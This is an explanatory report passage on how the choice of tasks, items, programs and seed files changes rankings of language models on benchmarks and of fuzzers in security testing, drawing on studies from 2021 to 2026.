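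Zhang and colleagues removed this difference by giving every model the same extra training. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and 24 benchmarks. They trained a copy of each model on each benchmark's training examples, then tested it on separate questions. This produced 1,464 trained models.

With the extra training, the average tau between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs they put in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Natural Questions Open, which asks factual questions, had been an outlier, but its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The tau between the two mathematics benchmarks, which had disagreed almost as much as benchmarks on unrelated subjects, rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

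The extra training could have created this agreement artificially, for example by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by how well they predicted ordinary text before the extra training. For models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, this ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after training, so much of the common order existed beforehand. For models that had already learned to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51.

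The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such large differences in size make it easier for rankings to agree. But the size differences can't explain the improvement, because rankings of the same models agreed much less without the extra training.

A practical objection is that the method measures what a model could do after training, while many people use models as they come. Zhang and colleagues recommend it as an addition to ordinary testing, mainly for people who plan to adapt a model. It also costs more, many benchmarks no longer come with training examples, and some companies don't make it easy to train their models further. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that needs no training examples. It uses a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and it brought the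 rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together.

There is also a theoretical argument for equal preparation. *Leaderboard Incentives* models a leaderboard as a game between developers who can each train for the test. Under current practice, the game has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. If the organiser tunes every model before testing it, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one stable outcome, in which the leaderboard ranks the models by their underlying quality.

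### Near ties between model families

The task mix can also vary within a benchmark, since each one is a collection of questions, or items. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) studied whether models with almost equal scores keep their order when different items count. They used five well-known benchmarks and publicly available models from five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Many people and companies upload modified versions of these models, so the ranking comparisons covered 204 to 673 models per benchmark.

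Zheng and Yang looked for items that favor a family. Suppose Qwen and Llama models with the same general abilities get an item right 70% and 50% of the time. Psychologists who design tests for people call this differential item functioning, or DIF. To measure it, Zheng and Yang modelled the probability that model m answers item i correctly as

σ(η_im + b_i + δ_if).

The term η_im is how well the model's abilities suit the item, b_i is how easy the item is, and δ_if is the extra advantage or disadvantage that the model's family f has on it. The gap between the highest and lowest δ for an item measures how strongly that item separates the families.

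They then divided each benchmark into groups of items with the same subject and similar difficulty. In each group, they kept the half of the items with the smallest family gaps and raised their weights so that the group counted as much as before. The new version therefore had the same balance of subjects as the original and about the same difficulty. To avoid choosing items using the answers they would score, they split the models into two halves by uploader, selected items using one half and ranked the other, then swapped the halves.

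The overall rankings changed little. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was between 0.900 and 0.948, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs of models from different families changed order. The order was much less stable for near ties, which Zheng and Yang defined as pairs from different families and uploaders whose original scores were at most one percentage point apart.

Some near ties would reverse in any test half as long, because shorter tests are noisier. Zheng and Yang therefore compared the selected version of each benchmark with 1,000 random versions. They kept the weights and the number of items from each group the same, but chose the items within each group at random.

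| Benchmark | Items | Tau with the original ranking | Near-tied pairs | Reversed by selected items | Reversed by random items (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,761 | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

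On the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random versions reversed as many near-tied pairs as the selected items did. On MMLU-Pro, the original order of a near-tied pair predicted its new order barely better than chance.

WinoGrande was the exception. Removing the selected items reversed about a third of its near ties, but so did removing random items (p = 0.689). It is by far the shortest of the five benchmarks, so a one-point lead amounts to about 13 items, compared with about 100 on HellaSwag. Halving the test at random reversed many leads that small. WinoGrande does have items that favor particular model families, and the pattern was similar in both halves of the models.

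The effect shrinks as the gaps grow. When Zheng and Yang counted all pairs up to five points apart, the selected items reversed the order of 7.4% to 23.6% of pairs on the first four benchmarks, compared with 2.2% to 5.9% for random items.

The selected items favor some model families, but this explains only part of the reversals. Near-tied models from the same family also swapped order about ten percentage points more often with the selected items than with random ones. For pairs from different families, the increase was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger. No family gained on every benchmark. The selected items raised Gemma's average score by about two points on MMLU but lowered the same models' average by half a point on HellaSwag.

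The size of the effect depends on the statistical method used to estimate the models' abilities. With a different method, the excess over random items on MMLU fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points, though the excess remained significant on all four benchmarks. Zheng and Yang also had two language models label the content of 250 items with large family gaps and 250 comparable items, but found no type of content that explained the gaps.

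The new rankings aren't necessarily more accurate than the old ones. Some items that favor a model family may test a real skill that the family has, and Zheng and Yang say their results don't justify removing such items. Their results do show that two reasonable versions of a benchmark, with the same subjects and similar difficulty, can often produce different rankings of models that score within a point of each other. Their data come mostly from closed-form questions and don't include today's leading models.

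### The leading models in late 2026

No model leads every comparison in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index, but second-placed GPT-6.2 Astra leads Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the index's science evaluations. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra is second to Fable on the physics problems of CritPt, on HLE-Diamond and in the share of factual questions answered correctly on AA-Omniscience. Astra beats Fable on two evaluations outside the index. One tests how well models build interactive 3D scenes. The other tests how well they understand and plan actions in the physical world, and Astra scores 79 on it to Fable's 75. If Artificial Analysis added these two evaluations to the index, Fable's lead would probably shrink.

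In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked recent models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced AI to have the greatest impact and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on these tasks, but they describe it as bad at software engineering. The overall ranking could therefore mislead a company that wants a model to write software.

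No Gemini 4 model comes first overall in either comparison.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the previous versions of the two leading models, provide a cleaner test. Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index based on the method of Ho and colleagues, and versions limited to mathematics or software engineering benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the general index by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics. Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. All three versions use the same kind of calculation, so the change of leader comes from the benchmarks.

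The two models also ranked in the opposite order on two general indexes. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points on the then-current Intelligence Index, five fewer than Fable 5.1. The task mix can't explain the whole reversal, because the two indexes also combine their scores differently.

Developers also choose tasks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the world's most intelligent. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* notes that Astra led nearly every row of OpenAI's comparison table. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, for example, it scored 97.6% to Fable's 87.8%. A buyer would have formed opposite impressions of the two models from OpenAI's table and the Intelligence Index.

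### When does the task mix matter?

The choice of tasks matters most when models have similar scores or when someone needs a model for a specialised purpose. It matters much less when one model is far ahead or the new tasks closely resemble the old ones. *SHELF*, a 2026 benchmark for library catalogue data, ranked 24 models that turn text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. The rankings on two collections of real library data were very similar, with a correlation of 0.958.

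Models in the middle of a ranking often move more than those at the ends, because they tend to have more close competitors. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe responses, using several benchmarks and scoring methods. Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest, while a model adapted for finance, usually in the middle, moved across nine positions.

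For specialised uses, a general leaderboard can be only slightly better than guessing. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effects of changes in a company, and compares its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. In 89% of pairs of models, the one that did better on the benchmark also forecast the real changes better. The figure was only 60% for LMArena, a general leaderboard based on people's votes between two answers. Even ranking the models by price gave 67%.

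The comparison with LMArena wasn't part of the original plan, and it covers only the 11 models that LMArena lists. The benchmark's rank correlation with the results on real changes was 0.92, but it fell to 0.73 without two changes at US banks.

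## What happened when fuzzers were run on the same set of programs?

The developers of a new fuzzer usually choose the programs they test it on, and different teams choose different programs. If five teams each report that their own fuzzer won, a reader can't tell which of the five is best. To get comparable results, Li and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on the same 20 real programs.

Li and colleagues took the programs from earlier fuzzing papers. Where those papers had used several versions of a program, Li and colleagues preferred the one with more vulnerabilities. The suite covers software for images, audio, video, text, compiled code and network traffic. For each program, all the fuzzers started from the same 100 files, picked at random from a larger collection. Each fuzzer ran on each program 30 times, for 24 hours per run. Two of the 160 combinations of fuzzer and program didn't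 work, and the rest took about 13 years of processor time.

AFL and Honggfuzz came from industry, and the other six fuzzers came from academic research. Li and colleagues first repaired some of the fuzzers to make the comparison fairer. For example, they fixed several faults in VUzzer64 and let Angora use inputs of up to 1 MB instead of 15 KB.

### Eight fuzzers on 20 programs

No fuzzer came first on every program. QSYM found the most unique bugs on five programs, Angora, Honggfuzz and MOPT on three each, and AFL on one. These counts cover 14 programs, with an audio encoder counted twice because QSYM and MOPT tied on it. Li and colleagues name no winner on the other six.

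They also compared each fuzzer with AFL by the number of unique bugs found in each run. The next table shows how many programs had a statistically significant difference. The last column is for LAVA-M, a separate set of four programs with artificial bugs.

| Fuzzer | Real programs won | Better than AFL | Worse than AFL | Better than AFL on LAVA-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSYM | 5 | 13 | 3 | 4 of 4 |
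| MOPT | 3 | 17 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Angora | 3 | 11 | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Honggfuzz | 3 | 11 | 4 | 2 of 4 |
| AFL | 1 | – | – | – |
| AFLFast | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 of 4 |
| T-Fuzz | 0 | 2 | 7 | 3 of 4 |
| VUzzer64 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 4 of 4 |

Li and colleagues write that T-Fuzz and VUzzer64 did not significantly beat AFL on any real program. But in their detailed results, T-Fuzz significantly beat AFL on gdk and jhead, and VUzzer64 did so on cflow. The table includes these three exceptions.

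With 30 runs each, luck is unlikely to explain the larger differences. MOPT and Angora did well on different programs. On infotocap, a tool for terminal descriptions, MOPT nearly always beat AFL (effect size A12 of 0.97) and Angora nearly always lost to it (0.03). On nm, Angora beat AFL (0.93), while MOPT and AFL both found nothing.

QSYM won on the most programs, but MOPT was the safer choice. MOPT's A12 against AFL was at least 0.5 on all 20 programs, so no weighting of these programs would put AFL ahead by this measure. Li and colleagues count tiffsplit as AFL's only win, but even there MOPT's A12 was 0.55. QSYM did significantly worse than AFL on three programs, including two of the suite's three video programs.

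### Four programs with artificial bugs

Judged by their results against AFL, VUzzer64 did far better than MOPT on LAVA-M but far worse on the real programs. VUzzer64 beat AFL on all four LAVA-M programs, with an A12 between 0.92 and 1, but lost to AFL on 10 of the 19 real programs it could run on. MOPT had the best record against AFL on the real programs, but beat AFL on only two of the four LAVA-M programs.

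LAVA-M was a popular choice. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the evaluations in eight fuzzer papers, six of which used LAVA-M in at least one experiment. Li and colleagues warn that artificial bugs follow fairly simple patterns, which a developer can learn and design a fuzzer around.

### Were earlier evaluations biased?

Li and colleagues point out that their results differ greatly from the conclusions in the papers that introduced the fuzzers. They infer that earlier evaluations may have been subjective and biased.

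The choice of programs could have biased a comparison. Four of the eight fuzzers each performed best on at least three programs, so the developers of any of these four could have reported a clean victory on a small suite without falsifying anything or even realising that their choice of programs was favorable.

The data don't show that anyone did this. A fuzzer can be better than its rivals on average and still lose on some programs, so a paper that claimed an average improvement could be right. Li and colleagues also didn't repeat the original experiments, so their results may differ from the published ones because of the programs, but also the program versions, the starting files, the length of the runs or the way they counted bugs.

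The evaluators also chose which programs to include in their own suite. Several of them, including Ji, had developed MOPT, the fuzzer with the best record against AFL. This shows how hard it is to find evaluators with no stake in the outcome, but it doesn't make the result wrong, and they published the suite so that others could check it.

### A lead that comes from one program

Li and colleagues call a bug rare if only one of the eight fuzzers found it. QSYM found 262 rare bugs, MOPT found 90 and Angora found 56. However, 204 of QSYM's rare bugs were in tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, where MOPT found four. Without tcpdump, MOPT is ahead of QSYM by 86 rare bugs to 58.

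The same thing happens with high-severity CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10. QSYM found 79 and MOPT found 30, but 57 of QSYM's were in tcpdump.

| Measure | Programs counted | QSYM | MOPT | Angora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare bugs | All 20 | 262 | 90 | 56 |
| Rare bugs | Without tcpdump | 58 | 86 | 55 |
| Rare bugs | Without tcpdump and pdftotext | 51 | 51 | 55 |
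| High-severity CVEs | All 20 | 79 | 30 | 19 |
| High-severity CVEs | Without tcpdump | 22 | 27 | 15 |
| High-severity CVEs | Without tcpdump and imginfo | 22 | 21 | 15 |

Removing one program can also undo MOPT's new lead. Without pdftotext, which extracts text from PDF files, Angora ranks first in rare bugs. Without the image tool imginfo, QSYM regains first place in the CVE count by one CVE.

These reversals are an example of hidden weights. Tcpdump is one of 20 programs, but the eight fuzzers found 209 of their 430 rare bugs in it, so it has almost half the influence on the total. Some of the 209 may be duplicates, because Li and colleagues told bugs apart with a form of stack hash, which Paaßen and colleagues consider unreliable. But duplicates can't explain the whole pattern, because Li and colleagues checked the CVE matches by hand and found QSYM's CVEs just as concentrated.

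This doesn't necessarily justify leaving out tcpdump, the only network program in the suite. For someone who tests network software, QSYM's result on tcpdump may be the most useful number in the study. But the totals of 262 and 90 could easily mislead someone who tests image software.

MOPT's lead in exploitable bugs depended much less on which programs were included. Li and colleagues used an automatic tool to judge which crashes an attacker could probably exploit. Across all 20 programs combined, MOPT averaged about 48 such bugs per run, and Angora came second with about 24. Angora would rank first only if at least five programs were left out.

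### Random selections of programs

Paaßen and colleagues tested more systematically how the programs influence the results. They used 42 small programs written for a security contest, each with exactly one known bug that can crash it. They could therefore check every crash against a repaired version of the program instead of guessing which crashes shared a cause.

The comparison covered eight configurations: AFL, four variants of it, and three fuzzers derived from it, including AFL++, a widely used successor. The configurations were ranked on each program by how quickly they found the bug, and the ranks were then averaged. The best average rank, 2.67, went to AFL with its slow, systematic first stage of mutations switched off. A version of AFL that uses a faster compiler was second with 3.82, and AFL++ was third with 4.11.

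The researchers then drew 1,000 random sets of programs at each of several sizes, from five to 35, and recalculated the ranking for each set. On some sets of 15 programs, the second-placed configuration beat the overall winner. Even with 35 of the 42 programs, AFL++ overtook the faster-compiler version of AFL on some sets and fell behind FairFuzz, which was fourth overall, on others.

Whether two configurations could swap places depended on the gap between them. AFL++ was an average of 0.29 places behind the faster-compiler version, or about 12 places in total over 42 programs. Leaving out seven programs would reverse their order if AFL++ was more than 12 places behind in total on those seven, or about 1.7 places on each. The winner's average lead of 1.15 places adds up to 48. Two of the eight configurations can be at most seven places apart on each program, or 49 places over seven programs,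 so the winner would almost certainly stay first in any set of 35.

Paaßen and colleagues mainly report the extremes among the 1,000 draws, which show how far a choice of programs can move a fuzzer in the ranking but not how often it would move that far. Each draw takes 35 of the same 42 programs, so any two draws share at least 28, and entirely new programs could change the ranking more. Paaßen and colleagues also acknowledge that the contest programs are less complex than real software.

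### Similar averages, clear winners

FuzzBench is a free Google service that compares fuzzers by code coverage. According to its developers, Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues (2021), a standard experiment runs each fuzzer 20 times, for 23 hours each time, on more than 20 real programs. New fuzzers run on the same programs instead of ones chosen for them, which removes one source of bias.

*Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) describes a FuzzBench report from April 2022 that covers 11 fuzzers and 23 programs. Most of the fuzzers had an average rank within one place of 5.5, so overall they looked about equally good. But the rankings varied widely from program to program, and there were often clear winners on individual programs.

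Fuzzers with the same average rank near the middle can have very different records. Out of 11 fuzzers, one that came first on half of the programs and last on the other half would have an average rank of 6, and so would one that came sixth on every program. In either case, someone who wants to test a single program would learn little from the overall ranking, but choosing the right fuzzer for that program could make a large difference.

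Some fuzzers are better overall than others. FuzzBench's *2024-05-22-bases report* (2024), which Google published before the experiment had finished, gives average ranks for six fuzzers. AFL++ led with 2.04, followed by LibAFL with 2.26 and LibFuzzer with 2.61. AFL and AFLFast were far behind, with 4.70 each. AFL++'s average of 2.04 means that it often failed to come first.

*FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern among fuzzers for firmware, the software built into devices. It evaluated nine fuzzers on 61 firmware programs, with ten 24-hour runs on each. Hoedur found 150 bugs and MultiFuzz 144, and the others found notably fewer. Which of the two leaders did better depended on the program. Only Hoedur triggered the bug in one version of some radio software, though in just one run out of ten, and only MultiFuzz consistently found the bug in a program with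 a long delay loop.

### Bug finders that use language models

Language models can help a fuzzer create inputs, or they can look for bugs themselves by reading the code and writing inputs to test it. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 cover both approaches, and in most of them, which tool does best still depends on the program being tested.

In *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025), language models mutated the inputs for a fuzzer. No model consistently beat ordinary AFL++ across the target programs, though some did on particular ones. The models, such as Llama 3.3, were much weaker than today's.

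*Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (2025) provides a counterexample. It introduces G2FUZZ, in which a language model writes small programs that generate input files. Its developers compared it with five conventional fuzzers on Magma, a suite of real programs with known bugs, and report that G2FUZZ found the most bugs in all the programs they tested. They left out OpenSSL because they used file extensions to identify formats, and its starting files have none. This is good evidence that one fuzzer can lead across a whole suite, although the developers were testing their own fuzzer and the suite has only a few programs.

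*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models 12 hours on each of 11 programs. The models started from inputs that a conventional fuzzer had built up over 72 hours, so most of the easily reachable code was already covered. The coverage score is the share of the remaining code that a model reached. The table shows the average score, the scores on four of the programs, and the number of confirmed bugs.

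| Model | Average coverage score, 11 programs | CPython | HarfBuzz | PHP | QuickJS | Confirmed bugs, 11 programs | Confirmed bugs without CPython |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 0.314 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 7 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.298 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 4 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.290 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.282 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 2 | 2 |
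| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.250 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen3.8-Max-Preview had the best average and came first or tied for first on seven programs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was fourth overall but clearly the best on CPython, which runs Python code, and on the image library libjpeg. Qwen still leads in coverage if any one program is removed, but it is level with Kimi if both HarfBuzz and QuickJS are removed. Its lead in bugs is weaker, because it ties with GLM-5.2 if CPython is removed. Each model tried each program only once, so a difference of two bugs could also be due to luck.

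*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) tested three Claude models, all older than those at the top of today's leaderboards. In each of its 77 challenges, a model tries to crash a program in as many distinct ways as it can. Each distinct crash, up to three per challenge, earns 1 to 5 points depending on the challenge's difficulty. Opus 4.8 scored 196 points, Sonnet 4.6 scored 156 and Haiku 4.5 scored 58.

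On the 42 easiest challenges, however, Sonnet beat Opus by 114 points to 100. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to Opus giving up early. Opus used a median of 51 of the 100 turns allowed, while Sonnet usually used them all. Opus made up the difference on the harder challenges, which count for more.

The difficulty weights come from the same three models' results, which Sheng and colleagues acknowledge is circular. A challenge usually gets a weight of 4 if only one model crashed the program, and Opus was the only one to do so in nine of the 11 challenges with this weight. If every challenge had the same weight, Opus would lead Sonnet by only 107 to 103, and leaving out two well-chosen challenges would put Sonnet ahead. Haiku would still be last, with 54.

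## Why does a fuzzer win on one program and lose on another?

Programs contain different obstacles for a fuzzer, and a technique that gets past one may be slow or useless against another. In a FuzzBench report on 11 fuzzers and 20 programs, AFL++ and Honggfuzz each came first on at least one program. In *Program Feature-Based Benchmarking for Fuzz Testing*, Miao, Kummita and colleagues (2025) reran the two fuzzers on two of those programs, with five 24-hour runs each. AFL++ covered more code in bloaty, which analyses the size of compiled files, and Honggfuzz covered more in proj4, which converts map coordinates.

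The coverage scores don't explain the difference. Some researchers look for an explanation by generating artificial programs that differ in a single feature. Others measure the properties of real programs and seed corpora and relate them to the fuzzers' ranks.

### Checks for fixed bytes

Files in many formats begin with fixed bytes, called magic bytes, that identify the format. A GIF file, for example, begins with the six characters GIF87a or GIF89a. If an image converter rejects every file that lacks either sequence, a fuzzer that starts from an empty file has to produce one of them before it can test the rest of the program.

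Coverage feedback is little help when a program compares four bytes of the input with a fixed value in one step. An input with three correct bytes takes the same branch as an input with none, so neither adds coverage and the fuzzer discards both. Four bytes have 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. A fuzzer that guessed at random 1,000 times a second would need about 50 days on average to find the right one, even if it changed only those four bytes.

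Designers have found several ways around this problem. Laf-intel rewrites the program so that it checks one byte at a time. Each correct byte then opens a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps the input, and random guessing takes about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or roughly a second. RedQueen watches the values the program compares as it runs. If one of them appears in the input, RedQueen replaces it with the value on the other side of the comparison, which can solve the check in a few tries. Other fuzzers, including Angora, VUzzer and T-Fuzz, use heavier methods, such as tracking which input bytes affect a check or treating the check as an equation to solve.

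Checksums are a related obstacle. A checksum is a number computed from the rest of the data so that a program can detect corruption. Almost any mutation makes the checksum wrong, so the program may reject the input before running any interesting code. T-Fuzz removes such checks from the program and tries to satisfy them later.

These techniques take time that a simpler fuzzer could use to test more inputs, so they are worth using mainly on programs where a lot of code runs only after an input passes hard checks.

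### Why LAVA-M favors some fuzzers

Each artificial bug in LAVA-M depends on a 32-bit magic value. The program makes the faulty memory access only if part of the input equals that value. A fuzzer that can extract these values from the program therefore has a way to trigger every bug in the suite.

This helps explain why VUzzer64 did so much better against AFL on LAVA-M than on real programs. Angora and T-Fuzz, which also have methods for magic bytes, did well on LAVA-M too.

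Results on the suite can also mislead readers about which technique produced a win. Angora's designers presented it as a fuzzer that uses gradient descent, changing the input step by step to bring a condition closer to being true. Angora also extracts magic bytes, an existing technique. Wolff and colleagues quote a 2019 blog post in which Zeller, Just and Greshake concluded that this extraction accounted for most of Angora's success on LAVA-M and that gradient descent contributed little. Angora also did well on real programs, so the criticism is more about why it succeeded than how good it is.

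*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) recommends dropping LAVA-M from future evaluations. With similar computing resources, Bundt and colleagues could not find real bugs that earlier researchers had found, which they take as further evidence that real bugs are harder to find than LAVA's. Newer versions of LAVA insert more difficult bugs, but these still differ significantly from real ones. The paper suggests making the conditions that trigger bugs more complex than a test for equality and placing bugs further from code the program runs all the time.

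### Deep and wide branching

Miao and colleagues built the FeatureBench suite to test obstacles one at a time. They reviewed 25 fuzzing papers and identified seven program features that the fuzzers' designers claimed to handle better. They wrote templates with ten adjustable parameters and used them to generate 153 small programs, each with one bug. They varied the branches, loops or recursion (a function calling itself) in 103 of the programs, and magic bytes and checksums in the other 50. They tested 11 fuzzers, two of them in two versions, with 20 runs on each program. Each run ended when the fuzzer found the bug or after two hours.

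The branching programs convert the whole input into one number and then run a series of tests on it. Each test has two outcomes, so a program with a depth of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 endpoints, and one with a depth of 16 has 65,536. Only one endpoint contains the bug, and the programs are designed so that a random input is equally likely to reach any of them.

In a first experiment, Miao and colleagues compared AFL++ and Honggfuzz at these two depths. At depth 12, Honggfuzz found the bug almost at once, while AFL++ took about six seconds. At depth 16, Honggfuzz took 2,423 seconds on average. AFL++ took between 6 and 15 seconds on both programs, so it was the faster fuzzer on the deeper one.

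The number of endpoints alone doesn't explain Honggfuzz's slowdown. Depth 16 has 16 times as many endpoints as depth 12, so a fuzzer that guessed at random at a constant speed would take 16 times as long. Honggfuzz averaged 2,423 seconds at depth 16, so at that ratio it would have taken about 150 seconds at depth 12, but it was far faster.

Width matters separately from depth. FeatureBench's wide programs have only two levels of questions, but each question has between 32 and 256 possible answers. The widest program has 256² = 65,536 endpoints, as many as the deepest one. RedQueen found the bug in all eight deep programs but in only one of the 16 wide ones.

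A plausible reason is that RedQueen's main technique doesn't suit these programs. It searches the input for the values that a program compares, but these programs compare a number calculated from the whole input, and that number normally won't appear in the input. A wide program makes long chains of these comparisons, and RedQueen may waste time on each one. Laf-intel, the other fuzzer that Miao and colleagues chose for its handling of magic bytes, had the second-worst result on the wide programs.

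### Results by feature

The next table shows how many programs each fuzzer solved, meaning it found the bug within the time limit. In the "long loop" programs, the bug appears only when a loop repeats a certain number of times, between 5 and 100,000, so the input must be at least that long. In the "repeated character" programs, the input must also contain the same character 50 to 500 times in a row.

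| Fuzzer | Deep branching (8) | Wide branching (16) | Long loop (10) | Loop, repeated character (10) | Recursion, repeated character (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | 8 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MOPT | 8 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MemLock (both versions) | 8 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| EcoFuzz | 8 | 16 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| TortoiseFuzz, block version | 8 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| FairFuzz | 8 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
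| AFL++ | 8 | 16 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Honggfuzz | 8 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| AFLFast | 8 | 16 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| RedQueen | 8 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Laf-intel | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| TortoiseFuzz, loop version | 7 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

RedQueen and Laf-intel did badly on programs with wide branching but solved every program with loops or recursion, and the number of repetitions had little effect on how long the two fuzzers took. AFL++ solved all the programs with wide branching but only two of the ten with long loops.

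Some results don't match what the fuzzers' designers claimed. TortoiseFuzz's designers argued that loops are closely related to memory errors, and one version of the fuzzer uses loops to decide which inputs are promising. That version solved two of the ten long-loop programs, while the version without this emphasis solved all ten. The results better support the claim by EcoFuzz's designers that it wastes less effort. EcoFuzz solved every branching program, and its running time was only weakly related to the programs' depth or width.

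Miao and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between the strength of each feature and the time a fuzzer needed. For depth, rho was 0.89 for AFL++ and 0.37 for Honggfuzz. *Program Feature-based Fuzzing Benchmarking* (Miao, 2025), a shorter account, concludes that depth has a stronger effect than width and that AFL++ is the fuzzer most sensitive to complex branching.

Rho measures how consistently the time rises, not how much it rises. AFL++ slowed down consistently but only by a few seconds, while Honggfuzz went from almost no time to 40 minutes. A user would usually care more about a slowdown like Honggfuzz's. Width also looks more important when judged by the number of programs solved. Only two of the 13 fuzzer versions failed on any deep program, but five failed on at least one wide program.

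A feature can also have an effect its designers didn't expect. In one set of programs, Miao and colleagues made the branch with the bug less and less likely. In the most extreme case, a random input was meant to have a 1 in 8¹⁰ chance of reaching it, or about one in a billion. Every fuzzer still solved all of these programs, and 11 of the 13 fuzzer versions were significantly faster when the branch was rarer. Coverage feedback could explain how they found the bug at all, since each condition an input satisfies leads to new code, but it doesn't explain why rarer branches took less time.

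AFL++ also had a surprising result on programs with loops. It solved all ten that had the repeated-character condition, with 50 to 500 repetitions, even though this condition should make a bug harder to reach. Without the condition, it solved only two programs in total, so it must have failed on at least one of those with 50, 100 or 500 repetitions.

### The starting files

A seed corpus can remove an obstacle before the fuzzer starts. If the corpus contains a valid GIF file, the magic bytes are already in place, and a fuzzer that is good at finding them loses much of its advantage. According to the documentation for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the fuzzer works without seeds but is less efficient when the program expects complex, structured input. The documentation recommends a varied set of valid and invalid files as seeds.

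Wolff and colleagues give an example where changing the seeds reverses the ranking of fuzzers on the same program. They ran four fuzzers on lcms, a color management library. AFL and AFL++ belong to one family, and Entropic is a variant of LibFuzzer. In one experiment, the seeds came from files that LibFuzzer had generated in many earlier runs, and in the other, from files that AFL had generated. The table shows the chance that a run of one fuzzer covered more code than a run of another (effect size A12).

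| Comparison | Seeds from LibFuzzer | Seeds from AFL |
|---|---|---|
| AFL beats LibFuzzer | 85% | under 1% |
| AFL++ beats LibFuzzer | 94% | 60% |
| Entropic beats LibFuzzer | 94% | 77% |
| AFL++ beats AFL | 73% | 89% |
| AFL++ beats Entropic | 67% | 40% |
| Entropic beats AFL | 59% | 100% |

AFL++ came first and LibFuzzer last when the fuzzers started from LibFuzzer's seeds, but Entropic came first and AFL last when they started from AFL's seeds. Wolff and colleagues put LibFuzzer second and AFL++ third with AFL's seeds, although the 60% effect size they report favors AFL++.

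AFL's seeds were worse than LibFuzzer's for all four fuzzers, but they hurt AFL and its fork AFL++ most. An AFL run that started from AFL's seeds had only a 4% chance of covering more code than one that started from LibFuzzer's. The chance was 8% for AFL++, 15% for Entropic and 18% for LibFuzzer. One likely reason is that AFL can find what its own seeds contain anyway, while another fuzzer's seeds are more likely to reach code that AFL would struggle to reach.

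### Ranks on real programs with varied seeds

The lcms example covers one program and two sources of seeds. In the main experiment of their 2022 paper, Wolff and colleagues ran the same four fuzzers on 11 other real programs from FuzzBench, including a font renderer, a database and two image libraries. Each fuzzer ran 24 times on each program, for 24 hours each time, for a total of 1,056 runs.

Wolff and colleagues drew a new random corpus of seed files for each of the 24 trials on a program and gave it to all four fuzzers, whereas evaluators normally repeat a run with the same seeds. The files came from large collections that Google's OSS-Fuzz service built up over years of fuzzing. They varied the size of the corpus, choosing small ones more often than large ones. If every size had been equally likely, most of the corpora might have covered nearly all the code that the full collection covers,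 leaving little variation to study.

For each corpus, they recorded the number of files, their average size, how long the program took to process them and how much code the files covered before fuzzing began. For each program, they recorded the size of its machine code, the share of comparisons that test for equality or inequality and the share of calls to outside libraries.

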